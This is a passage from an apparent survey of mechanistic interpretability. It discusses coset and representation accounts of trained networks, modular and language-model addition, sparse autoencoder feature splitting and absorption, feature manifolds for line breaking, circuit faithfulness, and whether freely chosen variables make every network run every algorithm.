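Two descriptions of a network are equivalent if they make the same predictions for every input and every intervention, so no experiment could show that one is right and the other wrong. Counting shared cosets is equivalent to taking the trace of P(ab) × P(inverse of c), and the 25 coset answers are equivalent to the matrix P(ab).

Other claims led to predictions that failed. Cosets alone don't explain why each neuron uses a single representation. The claim that the matrices appear nowhere in the weights was also too strong, since left(a), right(b) and out(c) are all simple functions of ρ. The second step of the matrix algorithm is ambiguous. It is correct if "multiply" means that the hidden layer makes ρ(ab) available to the output, but wrong for the networks that fit the ρ-set description if "multiply" means that neurons compute products of matrix entries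 and add them up. Wu and colleagues describe this step as a black box in the original account.

Later papers disagree about the outcome. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the representation algorithm as the established finding. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with connecting the two accounts and treats the difference as one of level of detail. The full matrix in the standard representation distinguishes all 120 permutations, while one of its vectors, such as ρ(ab)u5, distinguishes only the five cosets, so each coset variable is a coarse-graining of the matrix.

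### One template for modular addition

Researchers have also explained networks that add numbers modulo n in several ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes two mechanisms found mainly in networks trained with different settings, so its two accounts don't describe the same mechanism.

The shared idea is to place the numbers on a circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example 55 + 71 modulo 113. Turning by 55 and then 71 steps on a circle of 113 steps gives 126 steps, which is one full turn plus 13. The neighbors of 13 on the circle also get high scores, so the network uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency f, each step is f times as long, so 13 has different neighbors on each circle. In the representation algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues, each frequency is a different irreducible representation.

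McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use variations of one method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, we can find 7 + 12 modulo 15 from the remainders of 19 after division by 3 and by 5, which are 1 and 4. The numbers below 15 with remainder 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. Those with remainder 4 after division by 5 are 4, 9 and 14. Only 4 is in both sets, so it is the answer. Each set is a coset. A neuron with frequency 5 takes the same value on every member of the first set, and a neuron with frequency 3 does so on the second.

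A prime modulus has no such cosets, but a circle still groups numbers roughly. Take 7 + 10 modulo 13, which is also 4, and use the frequencies 4 and 3. In the simplified model of McCracken and colleagues, the score of a candidate c is the sum of the cosines of its angles from the correct answer:

| Candidate | Frequency 4 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 8 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
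| 1 or 7 | 0.89 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| 10 or 11 | 0.57 | −0.75 | −0.18 |
| 3 or 5 | −0.35 | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| 9 or 12 | −0.97 | 0.57 | −0.40 |
| 2 or 6 | −0.75 | −0.97 | −1.72 |

Frequency 4 favors 0, 1, 4, 7, 8, 10 and 11, which include all four candidates with remainder 1 after division by 3 (1, 4, 7 and 10). McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a set like this, whose numbers lie within a few steps of each other on the rearranged circle. Frequency 3 favors another approximate coset, and only 0, 4 and 8 are in both. Adding frequency 1 would raise the total for 4 to 3.00 and keep the others at 0.65 or less.

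McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives a 90% chance that six random frequencies put the correct answer ahead by at least 0.6. In practice, networks with trainable embeddings learn three to seven frequencies.

They tested networks with one to four layers, including the clock and pizza designs. In the networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with a fitted sum of sine curves and keep 100% accuracy. In the transformers, neurons after the first layer needed extra terms that depend on a and b together. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, all the designs favored frequencies that use them.

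This coarse template unifies the accounts by leaving out the point on which they differ. A clock network computes the angle of the sum, while a pizza network averages the points for a and b. The template requires only that groups of neurons favor approximate cosets containing the answer, however the network computes which ones those are. The definition of an approximate coset is also loose, since it allows any run of steps on the rearranged circle, even one that covers all the numbers. Most of the empirical content is in the fitted curves and the small number of frequencies.

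*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unifying hypothesis. If each of two numbers is a point on a circle, the pair is a point on a torus (the surface of a ring), and adding the numbers maps the torus to a circle. Under this hypothesis, different network designs all compute this map, but through different intermediate steps.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets. They support this with the coset results for permutations, which they think refuted the representation algorithm. But the 100 permutation networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both coset and representation structure, so an explanation based only on approximate cosets would probably leave the same gap as one based on exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues didn't test any groups between cyclic groups, in which the group operation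 is modular addition, and permutation groups. Another 2026 paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, uses representations instead and develops a theory of how training produces them for any finite group.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition from text along with everything else, and they are far too large for the full analysis that is possible with 128 neurons. Three accounts of how they add have become prominent.

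Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for a number's size with circles of several periods. On a circle of period 10, for example, 36 and 46 share a position. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating, as in the clock mechanism. They used interventions to show that the helix matters for addition, and fitted helices to the outputs of attention heads and of the layers between them, and to the inputs of single neurons.

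*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) instead describes a "bag of heuristics" spread over individual neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron in layer 30 favors "5", "05" and "005". The researchers gave it two labels, one for results that fit a digit pattern and one for results within a range.

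The third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in terms of groups of learned features, which a later section discusses. It describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly.

Only the first two accounts cover any of the same models. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with six to seven billion parameters, and they studied different versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside teams can't apply their methods to it.

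A made-up network shows how all three accounts could be correct. Suppose that it represents the sum s of two numbers on a circle of period 10 and on a circle of period 100, and that two neurons read these circles:

```
first neuron  = ReLU( cos( 2π(s − 5)/10 )   − 0.9 )
second neuron = ReLU( cos( 2π(s − 95)/100 ) − 0.9 )
```

For sums between 0 and 198, the first neuron fires only if the sum ends in 5, and the second only if the sum is from 88 to 102 or, one turn further around the circle, from 188 to 198. Both fire for 36 + 59, and 95 is the only sum up to 187 for which they do. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this network as computing with rotations, Nikankin and colleagues would find two heuristics, and Lindsey and colleagues would find an exact path for the last digit and an approximate path for the size. The heuristics are coarse-grainings of the rotations, because they record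 only whether the sum is in a certain region of the circle.

We need experiments to find out whether real models work like this. The accounts conflict if the heuristic neurons respond to patterns that don't come from the circles, or if the model gets a sum right only when enough of its neurons happen to cover it. Interchange interventions could test this, for example by replacing the period-10 part of the model's representation of 36 with that of 38 and leaving everything else as it is. If rotation accounts for the whole computation, the last digit of the answer to 36 + 59 should change from 5 to 7 while the approximate size stays the same, and similar swaps should work for other numbers. Neurons that recognize 36 in some other way would still push the answer toward 95.

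Some later work favors a general mechanism over separate patterns. Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, report that Llama-3.1-8B uses base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours of the day as well as for ordinary sums. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which describes the result, the model has no separate mechanism for each of these cycles and uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same paper cites Nikankin and colleagues together with Kantamneni and Tegmark as evidence that large models represent numbers on several circles at once, so it treats the two accounts as agreeing on this point. Reuse across tasks is evidence against heuristics tied to one kind of prompt, but it is weaker evidence against heuristics that respond to the sum itself, since any task that produces the same sum would activate the same neurons.

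## Do neurons, learned features or circuits supply a natural level of detail?

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the variables first and then searched the network for them. They would have less to decide if the network came with parts that fixed the level of detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say such parts would have to form a unique, complete set, and none could break down into smaller parts. They call such a set canonical.

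Neurons don't always supply a natural level of detail, because many respond to several unrelated things and a network can use quantities that lie along directions no single neuron matches, as in the "P and Q" network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to similar evidence from the brain. Researchers can still read task variables from a population of prefrontal neurons after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to one variable. Some studies of artificial networks, however, have found single neurons that have a clear meaning and change the network's behavior when manipulated. Hu and colleagues conclude that the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis, and that researchers should test it against the levels above and below.

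### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces neurons with units learned from the activations. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of entries from a dictionary:

```
f_i = σ( e_i · x + b_i )                 strength of feature i

x̂  = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ... + f_m d_m + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (penalty on active features)
```

The vector e_i detects feature i, and d_i is the direction that the feature adds to the sum. The function σ sets negative strengths to zero. Training reduces the gap between x and its reconstruction x̂, while the penalty keeps most strengths at zero, so each input activates a few dozen features out of thousands. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

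The researcher picks the dictionary size m and the weight λ before training, and the network doesn't determine either. The table shows five of the eight SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The last column measures how well the network predicts when it runs on the reconstruction, on a scale where 0 means no better than replacing the activations with their average and 1 means as good as the original.

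| Dictionary size | Features active per token | Reconstruction error | Prediction quality recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.876 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.915 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.949 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.963 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.970 |

Each doubling of the dictionary reduces the error, by 18% at the start of the series and by 6% at the end. The error never levels off at a size we could call the right one.

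### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits a feature of a smaller one into several, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) calls feature splitting. In its example, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. If the three together cover the same cases as the original, merging them gives back the original feature, so the two dictionaries give nested descriptions.

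*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an equally harmless split in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". Whether one feature or two is better depends on what the researcher wants to know.

But they also found a kind of split that damages the general feature. One feature in the fourth layer appears to mean "starts with S". It detects such tokens fairly well, with an F1 score (which counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.81 out of 1. Yet it doesn't respond to the token "short", although a linear probe on the same activations detects that "short" starts with S. A separate feature for the word "short" is active instead. Its direction overlaps with the probe's "starts with S" direction only a fifth as much as the main feature's does, but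 it is about five times as strong on this token, so it contributes about the same amount in that direction.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They tested for it by deleting features one at a time and measuring how well the model could still name the first letter of "short". Deleting the "short" feature reduced this ability far more than deleting any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, deleting the rest of it had no significant effect.

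The penalty on active features causes absorption. Suppose the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for everything else about the word. A dictionary with one feature along each vector needs both at strength 1, a total of 2. If the second feature instead points along the sum, that feature alone can rebuild "short" at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so a penalty on total strength favors the second dictionary, in which "starts with S" is off for "short".

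Chanin and colleagues demonstrated feature absorption in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their measure counts only clear cases, so it probably underestimates how often absorption occurs.

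Absorption also affects causal tests. Suppose we align a variable "starts with S" with the main feature and copy its value from "dog" into a run on "short". Under the algorithm, the model should stop giving S as the first letter. But the feature is zero for both words, so the swap changes nothing. The network does hold the variable, but the dictionary's main feature covers only an arbitrary part of it. We could repair the variable by merging the main feature with every feature that absorbed part of it, if we could find them all.

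### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues measured how much dictionaries of different sizes differ by inserting features from one into another, a method they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of features, so a feature from another SAE can be added to it. The reconstruction error falls if the smaller dictionary has nothing like the new feature, and rises if it already has a similar one, because the sum then includes nearly the same feature twice.

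There are too many combinations to try them all, so they used a rule of thumb based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature in the larger dictionary counted as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. They chose this threshold by looking at which features reduced the error, and a different model, Gemma 2 2B, needed 0.4.

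In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43%) were new by this rule, and adding all of them to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of the new features responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest features in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text that activates this feature, the smaller SAE's error is 22% higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's error is only 13% higher. So the smaller dictionary leaves out some information altogether.

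The remaining features in the larger dictionary mostly represent the same information as those in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues linked all pairs of features above the threshold, which produced groups of related features from both dictionaries. They then replaced all the smaller dictionary's features in a group with the larger one's. This almost always reduced the number of active features. The effect on the error is less clear, since the main text reports an improvement on average but an appendix reports that swaps generally make it worse. By adding new features and then swapping groups, Leask and colleagues could move in small steps from the dictionary with 768 features to one with 12,288.

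Two SAEs of the same size agreed much better, with 94% of the features in one having a counterpart in the other. This is a fairly loose test of whether the features are the same, and other studies give more reason for doubt. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Gerasimov and colleagues that individual features can vary between training runs while the subspaces they span stay the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability between runs among the failures of SAEs, alongside splitting and absorption.

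### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller one. Splitting can't explain this, because a split feature comes from only one feature in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger dictionaries were combining features. In their example, a dictionary with one feature for each of three colors and three shapes needs two active features to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with one feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one and so incurs a lower penalty.

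The nine-feature dictionary is larger than the six-feature one but no more detailed, because it merges color and shape into a single variable with nine values. With the six features, we can turn a blue square into a red one by changing only the color, whereas with the nine we have to replace the whole object. A larger dictionary can therefore be finer in some places and coarser in others.

To see whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE. Its training data were the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary, and it had to rebuild each direction from its own, much smaller dictionary of 2,304 entries, using four on average. The entries accounted for 55.47% of the variation in the directions. Many of the decompositions make sense:

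| Feature in the large dictionary | Entries that rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues, activities and actions |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

They tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, descriptions of the entries that make up a feature and asking it to pick the feature's own description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is easy, though, because the four wrong descriptions came from random features. Entries such as "scientists" and "German" are enough to distinguish a feature for Einstein from an unrelated one, such as a feature for rugby.

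The 2,304 entries also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each entry with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the part that sets their strengths, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. So a feature like "Einstein" is roughly a sum of more general features that a smaller SAE would find.

This is good evidence that the features in a large dictionary aren't atomic. It is weaker evidence about the network, because the decomposition shows which directions share parts, but not whether the network builds "Einstein" from "scientists" and "German". Almost half of the variation remains unexplained, and that part may contain whatever is specific to Einstein.

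Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. Their own tests found no size that was best in general. When they used a single feature to detect properties such as the sentiment of a review, the best size differed between datasets. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. (Another proposal is to choose the size that gives the shortest description of the activations, which a later section covers.)

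### Keeping several sizes at once

If every dictionary size has its uses, researchers can train several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did this with nested dictionaries in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The largest had 65,536 features, and its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features formed the smaller dictionaries. The training loss added up five reconstruction errors, one for each dictionary using only its own features.

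This removes the incentive for absorption. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" on its own. If it has no room for a "short" feature, its reconstruction is more accurate when "starts with S" is active on that word. A later feature can then add what is specific to "short", but it can't replace the general one.

Bussmann and colleagues show the effect on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features has one for female words, which responds to "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responds to "Lily", which now has its own feature. A nested SAE with 25,000 features has separate features for Lily and Sue as well as a general one without gaps. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared nested and ordinary SAEs with 65,536 features, of which about 40 were active per token:

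| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Nested SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

They also repeated the experiment of training an SAE on another SAE's features, with slightly smaller dictionaries. The second SAE explained 55% of the variation in the ordinary features and 42% in the nested ones, so nested features share fewer parts.

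Nesting increases training time by about 50% and makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate. It made no significant difference on models trained only on chess and Othello, where researchers know the correct features, and it did somewhat worse there when many features were active. Bussmann and colleagues relied on automatic scores and didn't test whether people find the nested features more useful. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training also doesn't guarantee that the same features appear in different training runs or at different levels of sparsity.

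The researcher still chooses the number and size of the levels. With three nested dictionaries instead of five, the reconstruction preserved the network's predictions better, but absorption was worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the predictions and the features' automatic interpretability scores got much worse. Bussmann and colleagues chose five as a reasonable balance. So nesting stops the fine features from damaging the coarse ones, but it doesn't identify the level that the network uses.

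### Ten features or one curve

SAEs describe activations as a list of separate features, but a list may not be the simplest description of a continuous quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can continue text with lines of a fixed width and break each line in the right place. Suppose lines can have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "aluminum" followed by a period, it needs ten characters, including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would fit. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the character count itself.

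Gurnee and colleagues first looked for features, using a relative of the SAE with ten million entries. Ten of the features track the number of characters in the current line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases.

They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among these points, which form a twisting curve in those dimensions, roughly a spiral. A smooth shape like this is called a manifold, the term used in the paper's title. Position along the curve represents the count, and the ten features are like markers along it. Gurnee and colleagues could rebuild each point quite closely from the strengths of the two or three features nearest to it, though the rebuilt curve has slight kinks at the markers.

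So the two descriptions contain almost the same information, and one approximately restates the other in different variables. We get a coarse-graining only if we ignore how strongly the features are active and record just which ones are. Counts of 47 and 53 would then have the same description, since both activate the two features in the example.

Interventions support the explanation in terms of the curve. When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. Within those dimensions, they also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, which changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line. These tests support the explanation in terms of features equally well, because the features lie along the same curve.

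The difference between the two descriptions becomes larger when we ask how the model compares the count with the width of the line. A simplified version, with a circle in place of the curve, shows how this works. Put a count of i characters at an angle of 2i degrees and a line width of k characters at 2k degrees. An attention head can rotate the counts by 10 degrees and then measure how well the two points line up:

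```
match = cos( 2(k − i) − 10 )      (angles in degrees)
```

The match is perfect when exactly five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 120 characters wide. But the circle isn't very precise, since the match is still cos(10°), or 0.98, with ten characters remaining. The real curve bends through more dimensions, which keeps neighboring counts further apart. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve in this way. Before the rotation, the similarity between a count and a line width is never more than about 0.25. Afterwards, it is almost 1 when the count is slightly smaller than the width. The model uses several such heads with different offsets, because a single head couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

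Described in terms of features, the same rotation becomes a table of interactions. One entry links "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" to "the current line has 35 to 50". If ten features track the count and ten track the width, there are 100 such pairs for every head, and it isn't obvious from the table that a single rotation produces them all. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden a complexity tax, and they think the feature description is true but needlessly complicated.

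The curve takes more work to find. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the model with probes and swaps alone and made little progress, because they didn't know what to look for. They trained probes for a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model keeps separate, and they expected the count to lie along a straight line. A probe that assumes a straight line predicts the count very well (its R² is 0.985, where 1 is perfect), so they couldn't detect the curve from the probe's success. They learned which quantities to look for from the features. Even then, they found dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks and could distinguish them only by testing them on artificial text with known line widths.

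Finding a curve also requires a quantity the researcher can measure for each input. A character count is easy to measure, but most of the concepts in a language model are much harder. Gurnee and colleagues used only features for the part of the task that involves the meaning of the next word.

They also argue that the ten features aren't an arbitrary division of the curve. Dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, perhaps because every count starts at the beginning of a line, which fixes the position of the first feature. This is some evidence that a larger dictionary won't keep cutting a curve into smaller pieces, but it covers only one quantity and three sizes, and some splitting did occur. In one dictionary, three features are active over the same range of about 20 to 45 characters. One responds to lines of any width, another responds more strongly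 to wide lines, and the third responds more strongly to lines that are almost full.

A neat curve can also leave something out. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares several ways of training a model to break lines. Training it to arrange its counts in an idealized spiral left an average error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 from training on the task itself. So the spiral may summarize the counts well without being enough to produce good line breaks.

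### Which parts belong to a circuit

A researcher can also keep the network's own parts, rather than learn new units, and ask which of them a behavior needs. Those parts and the connections between them form a circuit. Barez and colleagues compare this work to the extraction of finite-state machines from recurrent networks. The two have a similar weakness, since the circuit depends on what the researcher counts as a part, much as the machine depended on how the researcher drew the regions.

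A transformer consists mainly of attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between them), and each one takes as input the sum of all earlier parts' outputs. The table lists the number of units of different kinds in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A connection runs from the input or a part to a later part or the output.

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Layers | 12 |
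| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 |
| Connections | 11,611 |
| Connections, with each head's three inputs kept separate | 32,491 |
| Paths from input to output | About 10¹⁷ |

The query and key inputs to a head determine which positions it attends to, and the value input determines what it copies from them. In each layer, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP block or around it. This gives 26 choices per layer and 26¹² paths across the 12 layers.

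Different units can give different answers to the question of whether a part matters. Consider a network in which two later parts, u and v, both read the same head h:

```
u = g + h        v = h        output = u − v
```

If g is 5 and h is 3, then u is 8, v is 3 and the output is 5. If we change h to 1 everywhere it is used, then u is 6, v is 1 and the output is still 5, so h doesn't seem to matter. If we change only the connection from h to u, then u is 6, v is still 3 and the output falls to 3. A circuit made of whole parts would leave out h, while a circuit made of connections would include the two from h, whose effects cancel. Both are accurate, but only the second shows that the network computes something and then undoes it.

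Word positions raise the same problem. The standard test sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary", has 13 words and punctuation marks. Treating each head or block as one part wherever it acts gives 156 parts, while treating it as a separate part at each position gives 2,028. In the line-breaking task, Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps the line width on the tokens that mark the ends of earlier lines and the current count on the latest token. A circuit that ignores positions could list the right heads without showing that they compare these two places. But a circuit that separates positions is hard to apply to sentences of different lengths unless the researcher decides which positions correspond, such as the first name in each sentence.

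*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

| Behavior studied | Parts | What the researchers changed | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Whole parts | All |
| Recall of facts | Layers | Whole parts | Specific |
| Choosing "Mary" over "John" | Heads | Paths in the search, whole parts in the test | Specific |
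| Automatic search for circuits | Heads, MLP blocks | Connections | All |
| Documentation in computer code | Heads | Whole parts | Specific in the search, all in the test |
| Comparing the size of numbers | Heads, MLP blocks | Paths | All |
| Naming an athlete's sport | Heads, MLP blocks | Paths | Specific |

The studies also differ in how they remove the parts outside the circuit. To find out whether a circuit is enough for the task, researchers typically replace the activations of everything else and measure how much of the behavior survives, which they call faithfulness. For the sentence about John and Mary it is

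```
              score(Mary) − score(John), with the rest replaced
faithfulness = ─────────────────────────────────────────────────
              score(Mary) − score(John), in the full network
```

This is a stronger claim than the one we make when we drop a variable from an algorithm. When we dropped y3 from the algorithm for the network that finds the larger of two numbers, the rule for the output still calculated x1 + x2. A circuit test stops the calculation, so the result depends on what replaces it. If the replacement activations come from a similar sentence with other names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", they still indicate that a name should come next, and the circuit has to account only for which name. If the replacement is zero, the circuit also has to account for the fact that a name comes next.

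Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to choices like these, even when the changes look minor. They think the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the method used to test it, and researchers who make different choices may find different algorithms. The best-known circuit, found by Wang and colleagues (2023) for the John and Mary task, consists of connections, but they tested it by replacing whole parts.

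Circuits can also consist of learned features, and researchers are then free to choose how many features to include. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes circuits for two kinds of sentences whose first words allow more than one reading. In a Gemma model, the circuits had a faithfulness of 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 would match the full network. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, one of them scored 3.48, so the circuit favored one reading far more strongly than the full network did. When the researchers lowered the threshold for including a feature, faithfulness moved toward 1, but slowly and unevenly. In Gemma, a circuit small enough to read accounted for little of the behavior, and accounting for more would take many more features.

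### Grouping features by hand

An attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a circuit of learned features for a single prompt. An arrow from one feature to another means that the first increases or decreases the second. There can be too many features to read one by one, so researchers group related ones and describe how the groups interact. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues describe for addition run between such groups.

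Grouping features makes the explanation of the line-breaking task easier to follow. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activate features for the distance from the limit. These combine with features for the next word to predict a line break. The grouped graph therefore describes a short algorithm that subtracts the current position from the line width and compares the result with the length of the next word. Without the groups, the graph shows which ranges of the count are active on this prompt, but a reader has to work out that they all belong to the same quantity. The graph covers only one prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues needed the artificial text to establish what the features track in general.

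Some of the grouping can be automatic. To show how features split, Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs of increasing size and linked a feature to one in the next larger SAE if the two had similar strengths wherever the more specific one was active. They set the required similarity at 0.6, so the level of detail still depends on a researcher's choice. Some features had several parents, so the links didn't form a tree. To draw one, they kept only the link to the most similar parent, which hides when a specific feature belongs to two general ones.

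Gurnee and colleagues call for methods that find simpler structures automatically, whether curves or hierarchies of features. Hu and colleagues cite a result that subspaces recur between training runs although single features don't, which also suggests that groups may be more stable than their members. But a stable group can still be the wrong variable. The three features that are active from about 20 to 45 characters seem to belong in a "character count" group, but one of them also depends on how full the line is. We could test the group by copying all three features from a line with 40 characters out of 140 into a line with 40 out of 50. An algorithm with "character count" as its variable predicts no change, because the count is the same in both lines. If the model became less likely to break the line, the group would contain information about the remaining space, and we would have to divide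 it.

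## If variables can be chosen freely, does every network run every algorithm?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses new variables for a layer only by rotating its activations. If researchers could use any reversible map instead, almost every network would pass the causal tests for almost every algorithm that solves its task. Philosophers faced an older version of this problem when they asked which physical objects carry out computations.

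### A rock that checks for an even number of 1s

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any object runs almost any program if running a program only requires that we can match the object's states to the program's states in the right order.

On the string 101, the machine with the states "even" and "odd" goes from "even" to "odd", stays at "odd" and returns to "even". Meanwhile, a rock cools from 20.3° to 20.2°, 20.1° and 20.0°. If we match the first and last temperatures with "even" and the other two with "odd", the rock passes through the machine's states in the same order.

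This matching covers only what actually happened. Given the string 111, the machine would have ended at "odd", but the rock would have cooled in the same way. David Chalmers (1996) therefore proposed a stricter requirement. A program's state should have several components, each component should correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts should affect one another as the components do. The rock has no part that holds the current symbol and influences the next state. Constructive abstraction places a similar requirement on a network's groups of activations.

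### A theorem about unlimited re-carving

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this demand excludes very little when the variables can be chosen without limits. They allow any reversible map on the activations of each hidden layer, and the swaps use only values from real runs. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it.

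| Assumption | Reason to expect it |
|---|---|
| It is possible to list the inputs one by one | True of texts and digital images |
| No layer gives two inputs the same activations | Almost certain in a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | Seems to hold for language models in practice, though it can fail in theory |
| Each variable can have its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer | Modern networks are much larger than the algorithms |
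| The network solves the task | Researchers rarely want to explain a network that doesn't |

A made-up adder shows how a map can supply an algorithm that the network doesn't use:

```
h1 = x + y + z    h2 = x    h3 = y    h4 = z    output = h1
```

The first unit already holds the answer, and nothing uses the other three. Take the base (2, 3, 4) and the source (5, 1, 9) again. The first-two-together algorithm, with P = x + y, predicts 6 + 4 = 10 when we swap P. But copying h2 and h3 from the source leaves the output at 9, and copying h1 changes it to 15, so the algorithm fails. Now we re-carve the layer:

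```
P = h2 + h3    b = h3    c = h4    e = h1 − h2 − h3 − h4

back again:  h1 = P + c + e    h2 = P − b    h3 = b    h4 = c
```

In the base run, P is 5, b is 3, c is 4 and e is 0. If we replace P with 6 and translate back, h1 becomes 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, and the network outputs 10. The algorithm now passes, but the sum 6 + 4 comes from the translation. Without an intervention, no later part of the network adds anything.

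The theorem covers networks that hold the inputs in a much more tangled form. The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Give each variable its own coordinate in some layer, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and leave a spare coordinate in every layer.
2. At the input, nothing needs to change, because the network solves the task and its answers already agree with the algorithm's.
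3. In a layer without variables, leave the activations alone. They still determine all the earlier results, because no layer gives two inputs the same activations.
4. In a layer with a variable, choose a map that puts the variable's value in its coordinate and keeps the earlier results recoverable from the spare ones. The map back has to send every swapped combination to activations from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer.

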